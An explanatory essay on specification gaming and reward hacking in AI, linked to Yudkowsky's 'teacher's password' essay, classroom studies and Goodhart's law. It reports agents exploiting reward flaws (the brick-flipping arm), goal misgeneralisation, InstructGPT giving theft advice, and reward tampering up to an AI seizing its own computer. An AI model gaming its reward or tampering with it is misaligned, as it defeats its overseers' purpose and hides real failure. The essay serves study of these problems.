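# Specification gaming and guessing the teacher's password: how stated targets are met without serving their purpose

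## What is specification gaming?

Specification gaming is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The definition comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, which gives the everyday example of a student who copies a classmate's homework. The teacher set the homework so that the student would learn the material, but the marks depend only on the answers, so copied answers earn the same marks. The same problem can arise wherever one party states a target and another pursues it. AI researchers run into it constantly because they have to state their targets exactly, usually as a number that a program computes.

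### A robot arm and two bricks

The best-known example comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017). The team, also at DeepMind, wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up a red Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the learning program that controlled the arm (the "agent") was rewarded for the height of the red brick's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the brick. Stacking raises that face by about the height of one brick, but so does turning the brick upside down. The agent earned the reward by flipping the brick, which is far easier than grasping, lifting and aligning it.

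The intended objective is what the person who sets a task wants to happen, in this case one brick sitting on the other. The specification is the explicit statement of the task, such as a rule, test, reward or quota, together with the setting in which it applies. For the arm, it includes the reward formula, the simulated table, the physics and the time limit. Krakovna and colleagues include the training environment because an agent can exploit a false assumption about the physics as easily as a badly chosen formula. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended objective, in this case the height of the bottom face. Flipping the brick was a shortcut, a way of scoring well that bypasses the intended work. The honest route was to pick the brick up and stack it.

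The arm learned by reinforcement learning. The agent tries out actions, receives a number after each one, and training makes the actions that led to higher numbers more likely. In symbols, training pushes up the quantity

J = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive time steps, γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over the many ways an attempt can go. The designers' wish for a stacked brick enters this expression only through the r terms. If those terms pay for a flipped brick, then a flipped brick is a good solution to the problem that the agent is in fact solving.

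Popov and colleagues used a proxy because a simpler reward, 1 for stacked bricks and 0 for everything else, taught the agent nothing on the full task. Random movement almost never produces a stack, so the agent had no reward to learn from. They therefore added smaller rewards for the steps along the way, giving 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick, 0.25 for a grasp and 1 for the finished stack. They defined a grasp as the brick being at least 3 cm above the table, which they took to be "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". In a single clause that differs slightly from the famous version, they say the agent flipped the brick because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on it. They met this problem, along with several others, while designing the reward, and their trained agents went on to complete the stack in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. The story is good evidence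 that a small mistake in a proxy can redirect what an agent learns, but it doesn't show how often such mistakes survive into finished systems.

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, Rudner and Toner (2021) argue that proxies are almost unavoidable because machine learning typically forces designers to write down a simplified version of what they want. Someone who wants a robot to move a mug without breaking anything ends up with a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness. How much the simplification matters depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly search, training or incentives select for high-scoring behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error in the specification, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and come closer to the intended outcome.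 Accurate specification therefore becomes more important as algorithms improve.

When nobody can write a formula for the reward, designers can train a reward model, which learns to predict human ratings and whose predictions serve as the reward in training. Rudner and Toner describe a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip this way. People compared hundreds of pairs of video clips and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. A reward model is still a proxy, because it can predict the ratings badly and the raters can be wrong. In one case, a simulated hand hovered between the camera and an object, so it appeared to be grasping the object.

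Reward hacking is specification gaming where the specification is a reward or a score. Many authors use the two terms interchangeably. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, does too. It separates flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment, such as a simulator bug that lets an agent skip the challenge, but notes that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together specify the task.

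### Failures, surprises and wrong goals

An agent that misses both the reward and the intended outcome, like the arm that learned nothing from the all-or-nothing reward, is not gaming anything. Krakovna's *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), the post that introduced her list of cases, restricts the term to behaviours that are clearly hacks and excludes solutions that are merely suboptimal. Popov and colleagues report a borderline case in which some agents gripped the brick but never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. This resembles gaming the partial reward, but it is also suboptimal. The finished stack earned four times as much reward as the grasp, so an agent better at maximising the same reward would have stacked the brick. The flip in Krakovna's telling differs because it already earns about as much reward as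 stacking, with less effort, so further training gives the agent no reason to abandon it.

A strange solution can also be exactly what the task-setter hoped for. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a match against the champion Lee Sedol. David Silver of DeepMind, who was there, recalls in an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce how the 37th move of the second game broke the conventions of Go. It was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line, a move players learn to make only on the third or fourth. Some thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Go players now treat the move as reasonable. The move was not specification gaming, because DeepMind wanted a program that wins at Go and the rules of Go completely define winning.

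Goal misgeneralisation is harder to distinguish from gaming because the agent also competently does the wrong thing, but here the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) analyses an experiment in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, earning a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, so the agent could do well by following it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and accumulated penalties, although it received its past rewards as an input and could in principle have noticed the problem. Training had never rewarded following for its own sake, but following the expert earned the same reward as visiting the spheres in order, so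 the training data were consistent with either goal.

Shah and colleagues contrast this with a plain breakdown. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The breakdown did less harm, since an idle agent scores around zero and the competent follower scored far below that. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that making a system more capable tends to cure incompetence but can make matters worse when the system is planning towards the wrong goal. The problem can also arise without reinforcement learning. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes how the language model Gopher was given ten worked examples with two unknown quantities each, then responded to a sum with no unknowns by asking "What's 6?"

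Behaviour alone is often not enough to tell specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If the raters had seen few such questions, the model had learned "give an informative answer" from ratings that were correct for the questions they covered, which is goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may well have preferred the harmful answers, in which case the ratings were at fault and this is specification gaming. Shah and colleagues asked one of InstructGPT's developers, who guessed that the ratings had been noisy, and they leave the case open.

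Reward tampering means changing the reward, or the process that computes it, instead of doing the task. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a system that directs traffic and earns reward when its users are satisfied. It can satisfy them by giving good directions, or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach, which alters the preferences it is supposed to serve. At the extreme, an advanced system could take over the computer on which it runs and set its own reward to a high value. The brick-flipping arm, by contrast, left the reward formula unchanged and found an easy way to satisfy it. Krakovna and colleagues treat tampering as one of the challenges within specification gaming, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats it as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. Mild gaming can also generalise to tampering during training, as *The Troy Moment* (2026)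 notes in its review of earlier experiments.

### Whose intention?

Deciding whether any of these cases is specification gaming requires knowing what the task-setter wanted, and task-setters often have not said or have not thought about it. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped brick and Move 37 on one spectrum of unexpected solutions and write that they have no objective way to distinguish between them. Later definitions have the same problem. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a high-scoring action as gaming if the model's "developers or users" did not intend it, but developers and users can want different things.

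Showing the task-setter the result and asking whether it is what they wanted works for the brick, but it would have worked badly at first for Move 37, because people who knew Go initially thought something had gone wrong. Marc Lanctot, who was watching from DeepMind's London office, remembers an hour or two of uncertainty about what the program was doing. The answer also depends on why the person set the task. If the purpose was to test the learning algorithm, the flipped brick is a success. Krakovna and colleagues observe that someone who uses Atari games to compare learning algorithms has no reason to mind a loophole, since a high score by any route shows that the algorithm is good at finding high scores.

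Researchers often avoid the question by using a held-out test, a check that the agent cannot see or optimise. For the arm, this might be a photograph of the bricks at the end of each attempt. The test helps when it captures the intention better than the reward did, but somebody still has to judge whether it does.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, which announces one of the company's language models, describes a case where that judgement is difficult. In a standard test, the model acts as an airline's service agent. A distressed customer wants to move a flight, but the airline's policy forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets like theirs. To pass, the model must refuse. Instead, it found that the policy lets basic economy passengers change cabin and allows flight changes on tickets in higher cabins, so it proposed upgrading the customer first and then moving the flight. This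 was scored as a failure. Anthropic calls the solution insightful and legitimate, but adds that in other contexts clever paths around intended constraints "could count as reward hacking".

The model did not game the test, since it lost the point. If it gamed anything, it gamed the airline's policy. The ban may exist to keep cheap tickets inflexible, in which case the two-step route defeats it. But the customer pays for the upgrade, and the airline may be happy to sell it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, sides with the model, provided that nobody has explicitly told it to obey the spirit of the rules. The policy does not settle the matter, and the airline exists only inside the test, so we cannot ask what it intended. Without knowing that, we cannot use the definition to decide whether the model gamed the policy.

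### Where the fault lies

Krakovna and colleagues blame gaming on the specification, because the agent did its job of maximising the reward and the error was in what people had written down. When safety engineers discussed Krakovna's list on a mailing list in 2018, one of them remarked that the AI solutions all seemed to stay within the rules as written. Squair (2018), in *AI and safety*, replied by citing a principle he credited to the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, that safety should be judged against what people want because the specification can always be wrong. Both can be right, because a result can be unacceptable even when the mistake was made by the people who wrote the specification and not by the agent.

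With the robot arm, the fault seems to lie entirely in how the task was specified. Its inputs were joint angles, velocities and the positions of the bricks, so it had no way to work out that people wanted the bricks stacked. A language model, by contrast, receives its task in ordinary words and has learned from a great deal of text what people usually mean by them. If a system can state what the task-setter wants and still does something else for the score, careless drafting is only part of what went wrong. We already hold people to this standard when we blame a student for copying homework despite knowing what it was for.

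Some researchers have tried to build systems that infer what their designers intended. Rudner and Toner describe one such method, inverse reward design, in which the system treats its stated objective as only one piece of evidence about what is good. In experiments, this made systems more cautious in unfamiliar situations and more likely to seek correction. If such a system failed to infer an obvious intention, that would be a defect in the agent itself.

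The reply has limits, because an agent that can infer an intention may still not act on it. If training rewards the shortcut, it will push even a perceptive agent towards it, and the people who wrote the reward are responsible for that part of the fault. Different systems can also infer different intentions. On the airline case, Mowshowitz reports that Opus 4.5 found the decision tough and leaned towards helping the customer, while Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 all favoured the airline.

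## What does "guessing the teacher's password" describe?

Guessing the teacher's password means giving the answer you expect an evaluator to accept, without the understanding that the answer is supposed to show. The phrase comes from *Guessing the Teacher's Password*, an August 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk. The essay describes a habit of thought that people pick up at school and does not discuss AI. It is still a useful case to study because it involves only one person setting a target, one person trying to meet it, and a single question.

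### The plate by the radiator

Yudkowsky starts with his own childhood. At nine he had read popular physics books, including Richard Feynman's *QED*, and was proud of knowing that light, sound and matter were waves. Later he reached the wave equation in Feynman's lectures for physics students. He could follow the derivation but could not see at a glance why it was true, so he thought about it on and off for three days until it seemed obvious. He realised only then that he had never had any idea what a physicist meant by "wave".

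Yudkowsky argues that words are not true or false by themselves, so a nine-year-old can be marked wrong for saying what a physicist would say, even though this seems unfair. "Made of waves" is a pattern of sound that brings a hypothesis to the physicist's mind but may bring nothing to the pupil's. The teacher, who has heard physicists use these words, gives a gold star for them either way.

Yudkowsky then imagines a metal plate next to a radiator. The teacher asks why the side farther from the radiator feels warmer than the near side. A pupil who says "I don't know" can't earn a gold star or even credit for class participation. But the teacher has relied on three phrases this semester, attributing effects to heat conduction, heat convection or radiant heat, and probably wants to hear one of them. So the pupil says, "Eh, maybe because of heat conduction?" Yudkowsky describes this as an attempt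 to guess the password, not a hypothesis about the plate.

His test of a real explanation is whether it changes what you expect to observe. The physics of heat conduction passes easily if somebody uses it. The diffusion equation, which governs conduction, is

∂T/∂t = α∇²T

where T is the temperature at a point, t is time, α is a constant that depends on the material, and ∇²T is positive when the point's surroundings are on average hotter than the point itself. A point therefore warms up when its surroundings are hotter and cools down when they are colder. With a radiator beside one edge, the temperatures settle into a pattern that is hottest near the radiator and cooler further away. Someone who measures a few points with a thermometer can use the equation to predict the next reading. Writing the equation down from memory does not count. A pupil with no mathematics who pictures something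 flowing, and holds a match to the cooler side to see where the heat goes, does pass, because the picture has led to an expectation.

The pupil's phrase fails this test, since conduction predicts the opposite of what the class felt. In *Fake Explanations*, a companion essay from the same month, Yudkowsky explains that the instructor had turned the plate around before the students came in, so the near side felt cool and the far side warm. The students suggested convection, strange metals and other ideas, but none of them said "I don't know" or "This seems impossible".

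Yudkowsky argues that if "heat conduction" can explain a cool near side as readily as a warm one, it can explain anything, and the students might as well have said "magic". A hypothesis that assigns each outcome a 50% chance gives you no reason to expect one over the other. A physicist who took measurements could work out that the plate had been in equilibrium two and a half minutes earlier, that somebody had then turned it, and that it was now returning to equilibrium.

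The story illustrates a distinction, but it is not evidence of how real students behave. Yudkowsky's footnote credits it to a 2001 collection of science jokes, and he had called it a fable in an earlier telling, *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*.

Yudkowsky allows that "heat conduction?" can be a useful first thought, and he writes out how a pupil might continue from it. The pupil notices that this is only a phrase and asks what it means. It means the diffusion equation, but that is only symbols, so the pupil asks how to apply them and what they predict. They do not predict that the far side of the plate would be warmer, and the pupil recognizes being confused. Perhaps the near side only feels cooler, because it is made of a more insulating material that passes less heat to the hand. The pupil can check this by measuring the temperature with a thermometer. If that is not the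 explanation, the pupil can test whether heat flows through the plate in the usual way at all, by holding a match to it and measuring how the heat spreads.

The insulating material in this chain is close to the "strange metals" that one of the students in the companion story suggested. That was a reasonable first idea, because a hand is a poor thermometer. A cake tin straight from the oven feels hotter than the cake, even when both are at the same temperature. But the students didn't work out what they would observe if the idea were right and then check.

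### What the gold star pays for

In the terms used for the robot arm, the specification is the teacher's question and the rule for awarding stars, and the target is a set of accepted words. The purpose, or intended objective, is a pupil who can predict what heat will do. The words are a fairly good proxy for that ability as long as the people who say them have mostly learned what they mean. The shortcut is to predict what the teacher will accept instead of what the plate will do, by remembering phrases from this semester and picking one.

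The scoring makes the shortcut worth taking. If the teacher will accept exactly one of the three phrases and the pupil thinks them equally likely, a guess earns

⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 0 = ⅓ of a star

on average, while silence earns nothing. A worse guess would still beat silence, because a wrong answer costs no more than an honest admission. Charging for wrong answers could reverse this, and commenters under *Fake Explanations* argued over several ways to do it.

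The teacher also loses information. Suppose 30 of 60 pupils understand heat well enough to give the accepted phrase every time, while the other 30 pick one of the three phrases at random. The teacher awards 40 stars, 10 of them to lucky guessers. Those 10 pupils have learned that guessing works, and the teacher cannot tell their answers from those of the 30 who understood.

Turning the plate around can distinguish a student who has a model of heat conduction from one who has only the password. When the near side is warm, both say "heat conduction". When the plate has been reversed, the student with a model predicts something that touching the plate contradicts, while the student with the password gives the same answer as before. The trick works as a held-out test because the students did not know it was coming and none of the semester's phrases was the answer. It would work only once, and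 after a few such lessons "because you turned it around" would become another password.

### Reports from real classrooms

Teachers had described this behaviour long before 2007. John Holt taught ten-year-olds in the United States, and his *How Children Fail* (1964) consists of memos on what he saw. In June 1959 he wrote that most of his pupils' strategies were meant above all to avoid trouble, embarrassment and disapproval. When asked for a prediction, a child would say "I think it will sort of balance", an answer that is hard to mark wrong. In games of Twenty Questions, many pupils cared only about looking as if they knew what they were doing.

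A version of that game in which the class tries to find a number shows how the habit does harm. A question that splits the remaining range in half is equally informative whether the answer is yes or no. But in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, Holt's pupils still think only a yes is a good answer. Holt blames an education built on "right answers".

Another lesson in the book is almost a literal case of modelling the teacher. A teacher was sorting words into columns of nouns, adjectives and verbs. The class called out the right column each time, though as far as Holt could tell they had no idea what the three terms meant. Then a girl complained that the teacher shouldn't point to the answer each time. The teacher had not pointed, but as she got ready to write in a column, the children read the answer from the angle of her body.

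Holt called children who seek the right answer by any means "producers" and those more interested in the meaning "thinkers". He argued that producers tend to do better at school, according to a review by Aruna Sankaranarayanan. He did not blame them, writing that in a system that runs on right answers "they can hardly help it" (quoted by Jeff Johnson on a site for early-years teachers). Holt's pupils are mostly frightened, whereas Yudkowsky's pupil wants a star. If Holt is right, handing out stars more fairly would not be enough to stop the guessing, because a child who dreads looking stupid will avoid saying "I don't know" even when it loses them no marks. Holt was a close observer, but he reports impressions from a few classes and offers no counts.

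Feynman told a similar story about university students in Brazil, where he taught physics around 1950. They could state at once that light reflected from a medium with an index of refraction is completely polarised at a certain angle. When he asked them for an example of polarised light, they could not give one, although the classroom looked out over a bay and they had strips of polarising film in their hands. It had not occurred to them that water was a "medium with an index". He got them to turn the film while looking at the bay through it, and they were surprised that the light was polarised.

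He also found a table of results in a physics textbook for a ball rolling down a slope. The figures had small errors, like real measurements, and averaged out to the acceleration of an object that slides without friction. A solid ball that rolls accelerates at only five-sevenths of that rate, because some of the energy goes into making it spin. Nobody could have got those numbers by rolling a ball, so the author had evidently worked backwards from the formula. The table was a kind of password because it gave the expected answer without the experiment behind it.

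In 1973 Stanley Erlwanger published a study of Benny, a twelve-year-old who was making good progress in an individualised mathematics programme. Benny worked through the materials at his own pace, and an aide marked his tests against an answer key, with 80% needed to move on. When Erlwanger interviewed him, Benny wrote the fraction 2/10 as 1.2, because he added the top and bottom numbers and inserted a decimal point. By the same method 4/11 and 11/4 both came to 1.5, which didn't trouble him. He had noticed that the aide sometimes marked an answer wrong when he knew it was equivalent to the one in the key. He had concluded that mathematics was a collection of arbitrary rules and that his job was to find the answers in the key, which he called a wild goose chase. One case can't show how common this is, but it does show that a student can make steady progress on tests while holding mistaken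 beliefs that a single conversation would have exposed.

The best evidence comes from Harvard, where Eric Mazur gave the same physics students two kinds of test. He had taught the introductory course for seven years, and his students rated him highly and could solve complicated problems. In 1990 he tried the approach behind the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test about forces, written in everyday language, with common misconceptions as wrong answers. In one question, a heavy truck hits a small car, and students must say which exerts the greater force on the other. (The forces are equal.) His students found such questions surprisingly hard, and he later called his earlier success "a complete illusion, a house of cards". One student asked whether she should answer according to what he had taught them or the way she usually thought about these things.

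Mazur then set paired exam problems on electric circuits. One was a standard calculation of currents and voltages, and the other asked what would happen to some light bulbs when a switch closed. About four in ten students did much worse on the bulb problem, although a physicist would find it easier. This doesn't quite show password guessing, because solving a circuit by a memorised procedure is a real skill that gives correct answers. But it is narrower than the understanding Mazur thought he was marking, and he could not have detected the difference from his ordinary exams.

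### Is the guess a mistake?

Many readers of the two essays took the pupil's side. One commenter under *Fake Explanations* pointed out that "I don't know" has no chance of being the right explanation. Yudkowsky replied that it is still the rational thing to say when you don't know, and that hitting on the teacher's phrase is like guessing the passphrase to the teacher's login. A second commenter thought he was overstating the case, because "I don't know" may accurately report a pupil's beliefs and still be the wrong thing to say if the pupil wants points, since it earns none.

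The second commenter seems to be right about the pupil's choice. The guess passes Yudkowsky's own test, since the pupil has a definite expectation of getting a star about one time in three. Yudkowsky overstates his case when he writes that the guess is "not even a proper belief", because it is a reasonable belief about the teacher. But the pupil learns only about the teacher from the star, so a pupil who wanted to learn about heat has gained nothing. The commenter's objection shifts the blame from the pupil to the scoring, which is mostly right.

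Another commenter proposed a better response than silence or bluffing, which is for the pupil to admit to not knowing and then offer a best guess. The commenter reasoned that a teacher who cannot see the pupil's ignorance cannot help with it. The guess is also useful, because committing to an answer before hearing the right one keeps pupils alert and makes it harder for them to believe afterwards that they knew it all along. However, the gold star rewards only the guess and not the admission.

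Another objection is that everyone learns words before they learn what the words mean. A child who hears that light is waves may be starting to learn what a wave is. Chemistry courses present atoms as billiard balls, then as little solar systems, then as something stranger, and each picture is useful for a while. "Heat conduction" is also a much better guess than "magic", because it names a real mechanism, described by equations, that heated the far side of the plate before the instructor turned it.

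Yudkowsky replied that the child doesn't recognize the word as borrowed. Treating "light is waves" as a hint about how physicists talk would do no harm, but it feels like ordinary knowledge about light, so the child stops asking. He gives little evidence for this psychological claim beyond his own case, and some pupils surely do keep asking. He also concedes most of the objection, because his worked path from the phrase to the thermometer starts from the words he warns against.

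The January 2026 post *in defense of memorization*, on LessWrong, the rationality forum that hosts Yudkowsky's essays, accepts his criticism of schools but rejects the idea that pupils must choose between memory and understanding. It describes a lecture in which an Oxford biologist called urban sprawl a primary driver of land-use change around the world. The author happened to remember that human settlement covers 1–3% of the Earth's land, crops 11% and grazing about 26%, and so became suspicious during the lecture, when there was no time to look anything up. The author admits that these figures don't refute the biologist. A small share of the land could still account for a large share of recent change, but the figures gave the author good reason to ask whether sprawl was a primary driver.

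Education Next's *The False Dichotomy Between Memorization and Conceptual Understanding* argues that pupils who have not stored the basics in long-term memory find it hard to keep up when tasks get more complicated, because people can hold only a small amount in working memory at once.

These arguments are compatible with Yudkowsky's. The land-use figures were useful because they led the person who knew them to expect one thing and be surprised by another, which is what Yudkowsky thinks a belief should do. A commenter on the password essay illustrated the difference between knowledge and a password with a pharmacist who has memorised that grapefruit juice interacts badly with certain blood-pressure drugs. This is knowledge, however the pharmacist learned it. It becomes a password if the pharmacist gives the same warning about a drug that has no such interaction, just because "grapefruit juice"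 is the sort of thing people say about blood-pressure pills.

### The pupil who doesn't know

The pupil and the robot arm that flipped its brick both meet the target without serving its purpose, because the scoring allows it. But the pupil also has beliefs about his own understanding, and they may be wrong.

Some pupils know they are bluffing. They could say that they have no idea why the plate is warm, and if they needed to find out, they would know to start from scratch. The nine-year-old Yudkowsky was in a worse position, because he sincerely thought he knew what light was. Yudkowsky later argues that, without a teacher to mark the answer wrong, "Light is wakalixes", with a nonsense word in place of "waves", would feel like a good explanation to such a person. He claims that humanity spent thousands of years stuck with explanations of this kind.

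The definition of specification gaming covers both pupils because it concerns behaviour and does not require an intention to cheat, but the two need different remedies. A bluffing pupil will probably stop when bluffing no longer earns him stars. A sincere one may keep offering the right sort of word after the stars have gone, much as the agent in the experiment with coloured spheres kept following a guide that was leading it into penalties. Asking the sincere pupil whether he understands also does little good, because he believes he does and will say yes.

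### From the password to Goodhart's law

A March 2010 LessWrong post on the importance of Goodhart's law connected the essay to a much larger literature. The law, named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, holds that a measure loses the information that made it useful once policymakers turn it into a target. The post describes this as guessing the teacher's password "writ large", with people and institutions meeting their stated targets in the easiest way possible.

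It describes the process in steps. Superiors want some goal G that they have not defined. They give their subordinates a simpler and more explicit target, G*, which has correlated with G in the past. A few conscientious people recognize what G was and suggest a better measure, but most pursue G* and over time find every way of reaching it. Those who care only about G* gain an advantage over those who try to serve both, so the probability of finding G where G* is found, written P(G|G*), falls until the two are no longer correlated.

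Suppose that in the imaginary year group of 60, 30 pupils understood the physics and 30 guessed. Let G be understanding and G* a gold star. Pupils who understood earned 30 of the 40 stars, so P(G|G*) was 75%. If pupils hear that guessing pays off and only 12 still learn the physics, the other 48 will get about 16 stars by luck. Then only 12 of the 28 stars reflect understanding, and P(G|G*) drops to 43%, although the teacher asks the same questions and marks them in the same way.

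The comparison is weakest at the step about competitive advantage. In the essay's classroom, one pupil's star doesn't leave fewer for the others, and a pupil who understands heat conduction earns at least as many stars as one who guesses. Understanding is a disadvantage only if it takes time the pupil would rather spend on something else, or if the teacher gives out a limited number of stars. Firms, hospitals and schools competing for money or rank face this kind of pressure much more often. The post claims that the correlation eventually breaks down completely, but it offers no measurements, and in the invented year group a star is still better evidence of understanding than no star.

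## How do schools, hospitals and firms hit targets and miss their purpose?

In the imaginary classroom, one pupil's star took nothing from the others. A hospital that misses its target may lose money, and its managers may lose their jobs, so its staff have stronger reasons than the pupils did to look for an easy way to meet it. Between 1975 and 1997, a management scholar, a psychologist, an economist and an anthropologist each described this danger, though not all of them made the same claim.

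### Four warnings

"On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" (1975), by the management scholar Steven Kerr, describes mistakes in the design of rewards. An insurance company wanted its clerks to pay claims accurately but judged them by returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers are much more likely to complain about being paid too little than too much, so clerks who were unsure learned to pay the claim. Kerr also compared American soldiers in the Second World War, who went home when the war was won, with those in Vietnam, who went home after a fixed tour. A soldier in Vietnam who wanted to get home therefore had less reason to take risks for victory.

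Kerr blamed managers' fondness for measures that look objective, but he also suspected some managers of hypocrisy, since they may be getting the behaviour they want. Boettger and Greer (1994) argue more charitably, in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while urging the other can be a sensible way to do it. A university that promotes people for research and urges them to teach well may be balancing the two. As with the airline's ticket policy, an outsider can't always tell whether the rule has failed.

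In the mid-1970s Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, stated as a law that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more people will be tempted to corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. His police example shows both effects. Some American forces were under pressure to raise their "clearance rate", the share of crimes solved. Officers could improve it by not recording a complaint until they had solved it, which made the statistic unreliable. They also distorted justice by rewarding burglars for confessing to other unsolved burglaries. A man caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by admitting to more crimes, some of which he probably hadn't committed.

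Campbell conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one of his better arguments, he compared Chicago's vote count with its census figures. Officials guarded the vote count much more carefully, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided who got jobs and money, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions.

Goodhart's remark, also from 1975, was about monetary policy. Central banks had found stable relationships between the amount of money in the economy and other quantities, and hoped to steer the economy by controlling that amount. According to his account, reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened these relationships anyway, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that policymakers had chosen as targets. So he joked at a conference in Sydney that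 any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when somebody uses it to control events. In an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he says he is better known for that throwaway line than for perhaps hundreds of serious articles.

Goodhart's law can apply without anyone cheating. If a central bank restrains one kind of deposit, banks and their customers can move money into another. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) complain in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that people have applied the law so widely that its meaning may have become ambiguous. They distinguish several ways in which optimizing a metric can fail, and note that Campbell arguably described the problem first.

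The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) examined the spread of audit in British universities. She wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", as recorded in *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary of open scholarship. Her example was the upper second-class degree, from which an employer learns less about a student once every student is expected to get one. Her wording is catchier than Goodhart's, and also stronger because it leaves out his "tend to". Several of the studies below are hard to reconcile with it.

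### Rats, cobras and nails

Three stories usually accompany these laws, but only one is well documented. In "Of Rats, Rice, and Race" (2003), the historian Michael Vann used colonial archives to reconstruct a rat hunt in French-ruled Hanoi. In 1902 the authorities, who feared plague, paid hunters to kill the rats that had filled the city's new sewers. On one day in June the hunters reported more than 20,000 dead rats. The authorities also offered the public a bounty of one cent per tail, because they did not want to deal with whole carcasses. Soon people noticed live rats without tails. Some catchers were cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed, and inspectors found people raising rats on the edge of the city. The authorities then dropped the bounty.

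In the cobra story, which has the same plot, the British in Delhi offer money for dead cobras, people breed cobras to collect it, and the breeders release their snakes when the government cancels the scheme. The German economist Horst Siebert made the story famous in his book *Der Kobra-Effekt* (2001). British officials in India did pay bounties for snakes, but the usual retellings cite no colonial record of the Delhi farms or the release, so the story is best treated as a fable.

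In the story of the Soviet nail factory, planners set a target by weight and the factory makes a few enormous nails, or they set it by number and it makes thousands of tiny ones. The retellings name no factory or year, and much of the image comes from a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil* that showed a plant meeting its whole plan with a single giant nail. But Soviet managers did distort production to meet their quotas, as the American economists David Granick and Joseph Berliner documented in the 1950s. In 1959, Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because their targets were set in tons.

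### How a bonus can do harm without any cheating

The rat catchers committed fraud, but an honest worker can also defeat the purpose of a target by doing more of the work that is rewarded. The standard account is a model by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They were puzzled that so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure some of the work and pay for it. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores.

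Suppose a teacher divides the week between skills that the test covers (t₁ hours) and reasoning that it does not cover (t₂ hours). The school sees only the test result x, which equals t₁ plus some luck, and pays

wage = β + αx

where β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus for each unit of measured result. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus. In this invented example, the teacher is happy to spend ten hours on each task, and any other division of time has a personal cost of

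C = ½(t₁ − 10)² + ½(t₂ − 10)² + ½(t₁ − 10)(t₂ − 10)

The last term makes the two tasks compete, because extra hours on one make hours on the other more tiring.

The teacher adds hours to each task until the burden of a little more equals the pay for it. More time on tested skills earns α, and more time on reasoning earns nothing, so

(t₁ − 10) + ½(t₂ − 10) = α

(t₂ − 10) + ½(t₁ − 10) = 0

The solution is t₁ = 10 + 4α/3 and t₂ = 10 − 2α/3. For every two hours that the bonus adds to tested skills, it takes one away from reasoning. If an hour on tested skills is worth 1 point to the pupils and an hour on reasoning is worth 3, a stronger bonus has these effects:

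| Bonus (α) | Hours on tested skills | Hours on reasoning | Value to pupils | Cost to teacher | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | 38 | 6 | 32 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 36 | 24 | 12 |

(The last column leaves out the bonus because it is a transfer from the school to the teacher.) With the largest bonus, the expected test result rises by 80% and the teacher works four hours longer, but the pupils are worse off. A head who looked only at the scores would think the scheme had worked very well.

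Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus for a case like this, in which the employer can't measure the second task at all:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

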